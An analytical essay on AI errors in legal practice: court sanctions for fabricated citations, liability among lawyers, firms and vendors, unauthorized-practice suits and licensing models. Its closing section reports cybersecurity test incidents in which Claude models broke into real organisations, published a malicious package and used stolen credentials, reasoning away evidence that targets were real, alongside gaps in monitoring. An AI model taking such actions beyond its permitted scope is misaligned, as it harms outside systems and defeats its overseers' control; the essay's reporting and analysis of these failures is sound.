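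No specific rule clearly covered the lawyers' conduct. Rule 11 excludes discovery motions, and Alabama's candor rule forbids only knowing falsehoods. Judge Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power, which meant finding that each lawyer's conduct was tantamount to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

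The finding against the practice group leader matters most for supervisors. He had not used ChatGPT and did not know that anyone else had. Judge Manasco faulted him for never checking his team's citations or asking anyone else to, and she disapproved of his attempt to skip the hearing. This amounted to a failure of supervision, but she did not rely on Rule 5.1 or Rule 5.3. She released two other lawyers, who had not worked on the motions, and the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023.

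The most costly of these cases is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. In December 2025 the judge ended the plaintiffs' case and fined their lead lawyer, a Californian, $15,500. The fine matches the schedule of fines that the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) adopted the same month, which sets $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation.

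The judge then approved $94,704.38 in costs and fees. Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' local lawyer had to pay 15 percent of that amount, or about $14,200, for failing to participate meaningfully. Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court* recounts his argument that he did not work on the briefs and did not know that a local rule required him to review them. The client may have lost the most, since ABA Journal reports that she had been seeking $12 million.

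Courts do not always fine local counsel who break the conduct rules. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

The case closest to Rule 5.3 is *Doiban v. OLCC*, which the Oregon Court of Appeals decided in March 2026. According to Legal AI Governance's *Oregon*, a paralegal "verified" fabricated cases by relying on the AI summaries at the top of Google search results. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and rejected the defense that the office had a policy against AI. An appropriate instruction to the paralegal would have been to look up each case in a legal database.

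Penalties in federal court have also grown. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions. His entries for one week in spring 2026 include two Alabama lawyers who had to pay about $35,600 and $55,600, and a lawyer whom a federal appeals court removed from a criminal appeal and denied pay.

The lawyers in these cases all filed text that software had written. The reasoning in *Wadsworth* would probably also apply to a motion that an agent filed under a lawyer's signature, but these decisions give much less guidance on an agent's emails, which no lawyer signs.

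### Policies protect the firm

Although Rule 11 makes firms jointly responsible by default, courts have often spared a firm that had an AI policy or responded well. Buchalter avoided sanctions in Oregon in November 2025 after one of its lawyers accepted blame and the firm promised more training, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees.

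Courts have a good reason for this, since a firm that would be punished regardless of its precautions would have less incentive to take any. But the practice also rewards written policies that lawyers may not follow. Butler Snow's lawyers needed written permission from a practice group leader to use ChatGPT for research, and the leader in *Johnson* had never received a request. A manager who receives no requests for two years, while most of the profession is trying the technology, should probably ask whether anyone is following the policy.

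### Discipline comes later

Licensing authorities move more slowly than courts. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. The city's lawyers reported the problem about two weeks after she filed the brief. When the judge told her to produce the cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions. The federal court fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely 13 months later.

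AI was only one reason for the lawyer's suspension, because the bar's complaint covered five client matters. For the false citations, the disciplinary board found that she had argued a position without legal support and knowingly disobeyed a court. It did not treat the false citations as a failure to supervise.

In 2026, a California State Bar Court judge declined to refer a lawyer to the court's alternative discipline program, which is for lawyers with addiction or mental health problems. The lawyer, who was accused of filing AI-generated citations, had offered no grounds for a referral, and the judge doubted that there could be any (Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*). The State Bar of California's ethics committee has made clear that managers could face discipline too. Its *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (March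 2026) tied AI errors to managers' duties under Rule 5.1.

### What the count measures

Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks (2026) reported the same month in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers.

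Whether cases are increasing depends on how one counts them. Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, although he may still find more decisions from recent months. Yet those 1,390 cases outnumber the 944 from all earlier years combined, so *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) could report in October that the cases "keep growing." Liu and colleagues also described steady growth, but their chart shows a running total, which cannot fall.

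Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, broke down the American cases for the Maryland State Bar Association.

| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| All U.S. cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Involving self-represented people | 308 | 405 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

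The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell from about 19 percent to 9 percent, and the share with a referral fell from 11 percent to 3 percent, although Langham describes an ongoing crackdown. Even if every fine in 2026 had gone to a lawyer, more than three-quarters of the lawyers' cases would have had no fine by late July. The most common range for fines was $1,000 to $5,000.

Some of this decline is due to delay, because some of the 2026 cases will end in fines too late to be counted in Langham's July figures. An April 2026 version of Charlotin's database has 14 entries for American lawyers dated from March 31 to April 8. In five of them, the judge had so far only ordered the lawyer to explain. Four ended in a warning or admonishment, and five in a heavier penalty.

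The database also leaves out many accusations and false citations, because Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. Totals vary with the method of counting. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 cases with a warning label on Lexis, and 797 with one on Westlaw. *Handling Hallucinations* calls it chilling that all three include only people who were caught and whose conduct a court then wrote about.

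These totals don't show how often AI-assisted briefs contain fabrications. By late July 2026, cases involving lawyers were running at a little over twice the 2025 pace. If lawyers were also filing AI-assisted briefs at three times the 2025 pace, the rate of fabrication per brief would have fallen by more than a quarter. If they were filing them at only one and a half times that pace, the rate would have risen by more than 40 percent.

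The same problem affects the finding that small firms are the main offenders. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that about 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. That is useful for deciding where to send help, but it does not show that small firms are more careless, since nobody knows what share of the country's AI-assisted briefs they file.

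### Have sanctions changed anything?

Judge Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite." The number of cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a database of cases includes only failures of deterrence. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* and starts checking every citation never appears in it.

Self-represented people are a rough comparison group for lawyers. They use many of the same AI tools, but they have no license to lose and are less likely to read bar newsletters about sanctions. If sanctions were making lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should be falling. Lawyers accounted for 40 percent of the American cases involving either group in 2025 and 39 percent in the first seven months of 2026, a difference well within chance. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but it is not conclusive,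 because self-represented people may have taken up AI at a different pace and courts penalize them too.

Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline during 2026 mostly to better models and tools. That fits the comparison, since better tools would help both groups. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 fabricated more citations than an earlier model, which is a reason for some caution, but lawyers now have newer models, and many legal products look cases up instead of recalling them.

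Small fines might not work because risking them can cost a lawyer less than checking citations. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes two hours, worth $600 to the lawyer, that 5 percent of unchecked briefs contain a fabrication, and that half of those lead to a sanction. A $3,000 fine then costs a lawyer who never checks an average of $75 a brief, and the fine would have to reach $24,000 to match the cost of checking. These numbers are invented, and they leave out embarrassment and lost clients, which most lawyers probably fear more than the fine. Still, disqualification and orders to pay the other side's costs seem much more likely to matter than the usual fine of a few thousand dollars.

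Some lawyers will not respond even to a large penalty. Pfefferkorn found that many had not understood that AI tools could be wrong, so they could not weigh that risk. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, one of them in four within 30 days, although some may have filed the later briefs before the first sanction. Others cannot or will not pay. The suspended Ohio lawyer agreed to pay her $7,500 fine at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing.

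### Opponents report only some errors

Court sanctions depend heavily on opposing lawyers to find fabrications. In *Johnson*, the prisoner's lawyer found the false citations, and in the Ohio case the city did. Opponents have a strong motive to look, because exposing a fabrication damages the other side's case and may let them recover their costs. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

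Lawyers can also now check citations with a free service from Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes. It compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find.

The same motive works against the client when the error helps the other side, because an opponent who notices an unnecessary concession will accept it. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. People outside the firm may never see bad advice in a private memo or a useful document that an agent overlooked. A leak is somewhat more likely to be discovered, because the ABA's rules require a lawyer who receives a misdirected document to tell the sender, but this requirement does not cover recipients who are not lawyers.

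Suppose that in the example above, only one error in a hundred led to a sanction instead of one in two. The penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would rise from $24,000 to $1.2 million. No court would fine a lawyer that much for an honest mistake, so sanctions cannot be the main protection against errors that usually stay hidden. A lawyer who responds sensibly to the current pattern of sanctions might check every citation and spend much less time looking for what the agent left out.

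### Could insurers, clients or firms do better?

Clients can sue for malpractice over some of the errors that opponents have no reason to report, and the sums can be much larger than fines. The Ohio lawyer who was fined $7,500 also owed a couple $625,000, under a judgment unrelated to AI, for mishandling their dispute with a roofer. But a client must first discover the mistake, and a judgment is worth little if the lawyer cannot pay it.

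Insurance helps pay claims, and it could also encourage care. An insurer sees claims that settle privately, and before renewing a policy it could ask whether the firm's agents can send email without approval. The effect depends on whether careful firms pay less. Oregon requires lawyers in private practice to buy basic coverage from a fund connected to the state bar. Legal AI Governance reports that the fund advises them to use only closed AI systems, and that its 2026 charge is $3,500 per lawyer. At a flat price, lawyers pay the same whether or not they follow the advice. A private insurer has more freedom to charge by risk, but to do so it must be able to tell which firms are careful.

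Large clients have more leverage, because they can write rules on AI into their guidelines for outside lawyers and take their work elsewhere. That leverage had little effect in *Johnson*. A representative of the Alabama attorney general told the court that the office had not authorized any generative AI platform, and that the practice group leader remained its "counsel of choice." Judge Manasco cited the client's loyalty as one reason a reprimand and a fine would do little. An individual going through a divorce has even less power over a lawyer's use of AI, and may never learn of it.

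Firms are best placed to find errors before they harm anyone, as long as their policies require someone to check. Butler Snow's permission rule did not assign anyone to check a particular filing. After the court ordered the sanctions hearing, the firm promised a procedure for confirming that every citation in a court filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. That seems much more likely to catch a false citation than another warning email. A similar procedure for agents would have someone test a sample of the work that nobody outside the firm will examine.

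### Data that would settle the question

Butler Snow also produced a denominator, which the public databases lack. The firm hired Morgan Lewis, another law firm, whose 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in about 330 filings by the lawyers involved. They found no further fabrications and no irrelevant citations to real sources. The known problem therefore affected about two filings in 330, or 0.6 percent. Those lawyers worked at a well-resourced firm with good databases, so the figure may be quite different elsewhere.

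Researchers could do the same for a random sample of all filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) showed that such an audit is possible on a large scale by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 nonexistent references, and found that moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

For court filings, the researchers would draw samples from before and after a well-publicized sanction, such as the one in *Johnson*, both from the court that imposed it and from similar courts that had not. If fabrications fell faster in the court that imposed the sanction, deterrence would be the likely reason, since better AI models would have reduced fabrications equally in every court. If about 0.6 percent of filings contained a fabrication, detecting a fall to 0.3 percent would take roughly 7,800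 filings in each group. Software could do most of the checking. Collecting filings from state courts would be harder, because these courts hear most cases but, unlike federal courts, do not keep their records in one place.

Hidden errors would need different evidence. Insurers could pool anonymous claims data, recording whether an AI system was involved, what it did and who approved the work. They could also offer a randomly chosen group of firms a discount for letting an outside reviewer examine some of their closed files each year. Reviewers would examine the same number of files at firms without the discount. If, after two or three years, the discounted firms' files contained fewer missed documents, wrong deadlines and misdirected emails, bars would have good reason to rely more on inspections and less on fines.

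## Should the lawyer alone answer for the agent?

Fines, discipline and most malpractice claims fall on lawyers and their firms. The company that built the agent has no law license, so the bar cannot discipline it even when its product caused the error.

Suppose a five-lawyer firm uses an agent to calculate deadlines and file routine papers, and it works well for a year. One Tuesday night the vendor installs an update with a mistake in its list of court holidays. That Friday is a client's last day to sue over a warehouse injury. The agent treats Friday as a holiday and files on Monday. The court dismisses the case as too late, and the client loses a claim worth $300,000.

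### The case for holding the lawyer responsible

Under the present system, the client knows to hold the firm she hired accountable. She does not have to find out whether the mistake came from the vendor, the company that supplied the AI model or the lawyer who chose the settings. The firm also cannot easily avoid liability by contract, because Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer to advise on the agreement.

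The lawyer can often prevent the harm, too. The firm chose the agent and let it file without approval, and only the firm knew that this client's claim would expire on Friday. A lawyer who cannot blame the software has more reason to check the deadline before it passes.

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace." An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Lawyers' conduct rules supply such a person, which is an advantage over many other uses of agents.

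These are good reasons to hold the lawyer responsible to the client, but weaker reasons to hold only the lawyer responsible, since a firm that compensates the client could still recover the money from the vendor.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system that they had little control over fails. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

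One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, and managers had left the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

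The lawyer who missed the deadline also had poor information. The firm's screen showed a filing date, but not the holiday list or the fact that the list had changed on Tuesday. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but mentions an aviation rule that puts pilots in a position much like the lawyer's. The rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, even though software controls much of the flight.

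In other ways, the comparison understates lawyers' responsibility. Unlike reactor operators, who do not buy the reactor, a firm's partners choose the agent, decide whether it may file documents, and keep much of the money it saves. They could also have kept a second calendar, as many firms did long before AI.

The idea fits junior lawyers better. An associate may have to use an agent that the partners bought, with no access to its settings, and still sign what it files. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the court released the firm but reprimanded the lawyer who had signed motions containing a partner's false citations. That lawyer could at least have looked up the citations, whereas an associate cannot inspect a vendor's update to the agent.

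When a machine causes harm, its manufacturer is sometimes blamed as well as its operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that months of investigation had traced it to software before the accidents became public. If the bar investigated the missed deadline, it might find a software fault just as clearly, but it would have no power over the company responsible.

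### What a small firm can learn or negotiate

Lawyers have a duty to vet vendors, but vetting gives a small firm little bargaining power. Software contracts commonly let the vendor change the product at any time. They also tend to exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's remaining liability at about a year's fees. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025, for example, generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A legal vendor that builds on another company's model may face a similar cap when it tries to recover losses from that company.

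If the firm pays $9,000 a year for the agent, a cap of that kind would limit its recovery to 3 percent of the $300,000 loss. The firm and its insurer would bear the rest, because the firm cannot impose a similar cap on its client. An 800-lawyer firm might negotiate better terms, but a five-lawyer firm usually has to accept the standard ones.

Some terms also leave checking to the user. OpenAI told a federal court in 2026 that ChatGPT users agree not to rely on its content as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. That warning is sensible for consumers, but it gives a lawyer very little protection, because the client is paying for the lawyer's professional advice.

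A small firm might do better to ask for notice of updates and the right to postpone them for a week, which would be a small burden on the vendor. The firm could then have the old and new versions each calculate every deadline in the next three months, and compare the results before relying on the new version. That comparison would have shown a difference in Friday's deadline. Testing 30 randomly chosen dates would probably not be enough. If the update mishandled one of about 250 court days in the year, the sample would include that day only 12 percent of the time.

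### If a paralegal had made the mistake

If a paralegal had misread the holiday list, the client's claim would be fairly simple. The general law on employers makes the firm vicariously responsible for the paralegal's carelessness under the doctrine of respondeat superior, although Rule 5.3 does not.

The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an employee. If an agent missed a deadline, the firm could therefore argue that it bought a reputable product, supervised it sensibly and employed nobody who was careless. Many courts would probably still find the missed deadline careless, but the firm would have a defense that it lacks when a paralegal makes the same mistake. The client could be worse off simply because the firm had replaced a person with software.

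In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would remove that defense. They compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks for others, but lack human intentions. They would therefore hold the people who use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, without asking what the program meant to do. In general, they argue, nobody should owe a lower duty of care by "substituting an AI agent for a human agent." In the deadline case, a court could ask whether a competent person would have treated that Friday as a holiday. A competent person would not have, so the firm would pay even if it had supervised the agent well.

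Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid discouraging lawful speech and conduct, and that neither reason applies to software. The presumption could help with Murray's example of an agent that hides documents because of a biased algorithm, where it is unclear whether the agent acted knowingly.

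But a lawyer facing disbarment does have liberty at stake. It seems fair to make a firm compensate a client based on a presumed intention, but much less fair to take away a lawyer's license on that basis. Ayres and Balkin apply their theory to defamation and copyright and do not discuss professional discipline.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to find intention in the agent's own behavior. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker includes developers, deployers, integrators and users among those who might then answer for the conduct. The disagreement would matter if an agent hid documents, but it hardly affects a missed deadline, because nobody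 thinks the agent meant to file late.

States could also discipline the firm itself. Most discipline only individual lawyers, though New York and New Jersey can also discipline firms. In the deadline case, one partner may have bought the agent, an office manager may have left automatic updates on, and an associate may have relied on the calendar. Each could have acted reasonably given what they expected of the others, while the firm had no procedure for updates. Disciplining the firm would suit that failure well, but it would not compensate the client and would change almost nothing for a solo lawyer.

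### The vendor's share

The vendor could have prevented the error with the least work. If 2,000 firms use the agent and each spends half an hour checking the update, they spend 1,000 hours in total. The vendor could have compared its holiday list with the courts' calendars once, perhaps in a day.

Ayres and Balkin compare a harmful AI program to a defectively designed product, which courts judge by weighing its risks against its usefulness. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to users, each would owe a duty that depends on its role. The faulty holiday list would therefore be the legal vendor's responsibility, not the model maker's. In their discussion of defamation, they expect users, for now, to take reasonable steps to verify AI output, but say some systems may become reliable enough to depend on. As that happens, the case for making the vendor pay more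 of the loss gets stronger.

The client would have difficulty suing the vendor under current law. Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and many states restrict claims for purely financial losses. The Therac-25 patients were physically injured, whereas this client lost the right to sue. The firm has a contract with the vendor, but the cap may limit the firm's claim to $9,000.

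A legislature could make such caps unenforceable when a vendor's carelessness harms a lawyer's client. The vendor would then raise its prices to cover the risk. If one firm in 2,000 lost $300,000 to faulty updates each year, spreading that loss over every customer would add $150 to the annual fee, which would be good value for a small firm. But one bad update can affect many firms on the same day, and 40 such claims would cost $12 million, enough to bankrupt a small vendor. The vendor would need insurance, and some promising products might never reach the market.

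It seems better to let the client claim from the firm, and the firm recover the vendor's share, than to have the client sue the vendor instead of the firm. The client would still have one party to pursue, and the vendor would have a reason to test its updates.

### Suing an AI company for practicing law

An AI company that serves the public without a lawyer in between may face a different claim, the unauthorized practice of law. Pierga (2026) explains in *GPT, Esquire* that every U.S. jurisdiction restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, a rule meant to protect the public from incompetent advice. The restriction was once much looser. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practice law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so.

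According to Murray, a law firm may violate both Rule 5.3 and Rule 5.5, the rule on unauthorized practice, if its unsupervised chatbot gives a new client specific legal advice. If a technology company offers the same chatbot directly to the public, there is no lawyer for Rule 5.3 to apply to, so only the ban on unauthorized practice remains. Such bans have always allowed people to represent themselves.

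A suit filed in Chicago on March 4, 2026 is among the first to apply that ban to a major AI company. The insurer Nippon had settled a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024. When she later had doubts, her lawyer explained that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted." ChatGPT's answer was yes, and she fired her lawyers. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, followed by a new lawsuit.

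Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practicing law without a license and abusing the legal process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that any complaint should be directed at people who misuse the product. Nippon replied that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October.

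Kalish notes that Nippon sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals, even though Illinois's 1917 statute banning corporations from providing legal services looks like the obvious basis for the claim. Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promoting ChatGPT's help with legal papers while describing it as a word predictor that cannot give legal advice. Those positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms can be very useful without any understanding of the law. But the best evidence for Nippon's claim is ChatGPT's personal assessment, based on a client's letters, that her lawyer was misleading her, which is something no form book provides.

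Even if Nippon wins, people who get bad legal advice from a chatbot may not benefit much. Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, had to pay lawyers to answer the filings, and never agreed to OpenAI's terms for users. OpenAI says Dela Torre did agree to them, which would be an obstacle if she sued the company herself. In early 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

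### Does requiring a lawyer price people out?

Many people with legal problems never hire a lawyer. Pierga reports that self-represented people filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18 percent of filings by self-represented people.

Suppose an agent could prepare an answer to a $2,000 debt suit for $20, but an hour of a lawyer's review added $300. Some defendants would pay the $320, but many others would use a consumer chatbot, or file nothing and lose by default. Requiring a supervising lawyer therefore protects people who can afford one and leaves the rest with an unsupervised product. For those people, it is fair to compare the agent with no help at all.

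Low-cost AI help can still harm the people who use it. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, says AI can help people make arguments in the form a court requires, but its work looks convincing even when it is wrong. A Missouri appeals court penalized a self-represented man $10,000 for an appeal that cited invented cases, five times the amount at stake in the debt example. A person who would otherwise have filed nothing could end up owing more after using a bad agent.

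This argument supports some protection for people without lawyers, but it does not show that a supervising lawyer has to provide it. A state could instead license the service, require it to carry insurance and give its customers somewhere to complain.

### Licensing the service itself

Utah has tried something close to this. In August 2020, its supreme court opened a regulatory "sandbox" where approved providers can test services that would otherwise break the rules on unauthorized practice or legal ethics, according to IAALS's *Process Evaluation*. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, is not entirely impartial, because it developed the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox.

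IAALS's *Outcomes Evaluation* counts 76,216 services and 14 complaints by January 2024, with nine of the complaints about a harm such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. That is one complaint for every 5,444 services, although IAALS repeats an official figure of one in 4,011, which would mean 19 complaints. Three audits found no substantial harm to consumers. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the program produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value for each dollar invested in its first three years.

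The complaint rate is encouraging, but it probably understates the errors. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service for much of the first two years, and a family may not discover a defective will for decades. Nobody collects equivalent data on traditional legal services, so it is impossible to say whether Utah's providers did better or worse than lawyers.

More importantly for AI agents, Utah has hardly tested services without lawyers. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered about 79 percent of the services. Nonlawyers and software delivered the rest, also with some lawyer involvement. The court approved only one provider in the "high innovation" category, and that provider withdrew without serving anyone. The pilot ends in 2027.

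Arizona changed its permanent rules, and since 2021 it has licensed law firms with nonlawyer owners, as well as legal paraprofessionals who can represent clients in certain kinds of cases without a supervising lawyer. A technology company can therefore own an Arizona law firm, but owning the firm does not give the company's software a license to practice law.

England has come closer to licensing an AI service. In 2025 its Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts in court. The client must approve each step, and the system does not propose case law, which removes the risk of invented cases. The regulator still made named solicitors accountable for anything that goes wrong.

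Licensing the provider could make a large difference in the deadline case. The regulator could require the provider to test updates, report errors and notify every affected customer, and could suspend the service until the provider fixed the holiday list. No bar has these powers over the vendor that supplies the five-lawyer firm.

| Arrangement | If the firm ignored the update | If the firm took sensible care |
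|---|---|---|
| Lawyer answers under the conduct rules and malpractice law | Discipline is possible; the client probably recovers | No discipline; the client may recover nothing |
| Firm answers as a body | The bar can discipline the firm without singling out one lawyer | No discipline |
| Firm answers as an employer would | The client recovers from the firm | The client recovers from the firm |
| Vendor answers for a defect or negligence | The vendor may pay a share | The vendor may pay the full loss, if the law allows claims for financial loss |
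| Licensed AI service, with no law firm | The provider answers, and the regulator can suspend the service | The provider answers, and the regulator can suspend the service |

For clients of law firms, the employer's rule does the most to close the gap that agents create, because the firm must compensate the client even when every lawyer was careful. But careful firms would then pay for mistakes they could not have prevented, which is hard to justify while vendors can cap their liability at a year's fees.

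## Does the duty to supervise work as a model outside law?

Most companies that run AI agents have no equivalent of Rule 5.3. A software firm or a bank puts an employee in charge of its agents, and that employee's duties depend mainly on company policy. The lawyers' rule is an obvious model for something stricter. Its supporters say that the standard is tested and flexible, and that there is always a person the bar can investigate. Critics of human oversight reply that such a duty can assign blame to a person without giving them any real control over the agent.

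### What makes supervision work in law

Much of Rule 5.3's effectiveness comes from conditions outside the rule. The supervising lawyer can lose their license and owes duties to a particular client. Legal work is divided into separate matters, so a firm can limit an assistant to one file and can tell whose interests a mistake has harmed. In litigation, an opponent and a judge check the result. Until recently, the assistant also worked no faster than the lawyer. Other fields have some of these conditions, but seldom all of them.

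| Condition | Software | Medicine | Finance | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person with a license to lose | Rarely | Yes | Often, for brokers and their supervisors | Rarely |
| A duty to a particular client | To the customer, but not to everyone who runs the code | Yes, to the patient | To customers, but not when a firm trades for itself | Duties to the applicant and to the public can conflict |
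| Separate matters | Weakly, because projects share code | Yes, by patient | By account, though all trades meet in one market | By case, though one program may decide thousands |
| An outsider who checks | Sometimes, but most reviewers are colleagues | Rarely before treatment | Auditors and examiners, usually afterward | Courts, if the person affected appeals |
| A human pace | No | Usually, for treatment | Not in trading | Not when a program decides cases in batches |

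Medicine comes closest to law, and software is probably furthest from it. A programmer whose agent publishes faulty code can harm thousands of people who never hired the programmer, and programmers don't need a license that an authority could revoke.

Finance is the most instructive of the four. American brokerage firms have a duty much like Rule 5.3. They must maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep staff within the rules, and they must assign each registered employee to a supervisor. Since 2017 the industry's regulator, FINRA, has also required the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register, so FINRA can discipline some of the software's makers as well as its users.

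Even so, regulators do not rely on supervisors to stop a fast machine. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. A supervisor could investigate the program afterward, but only an automatic control could have stopped it in time. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires such controls to block erroneous orders before they reach the market.

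### Rule 5.3 and the 2026 security tests

Incidents at the AI company Anthropic show how the three paragraphs of Rule 5.3 might apply to agents outside law. The rule binds only lawyers, so this illustration is not a legal finding about anyone involved.

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability by having them try to steal secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the models broke into real organizations' systems instead. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's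 database. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no person intervened between actions.

Anthropic supplied the models and the prompts, and an outside testing company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Under Rule 5.3(b), each company could have had a supervisor with a duty to make reasonable efforts, so neither could have relied on the other's assumption. But while a court filing has a lawyer's name on it, neither company's account names the person responsible for a particular run.

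The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for AI tests rather than as four independent model failures. The incidents did share a vendor, but this view leaves out Anthropic's conclusion that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly to finish the task.

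**What measures were in place?** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the testing company usually checks whether a fictional company's name matches a real one, but missed a match in this case because of "human oversight," meaning that someone overlooked it.

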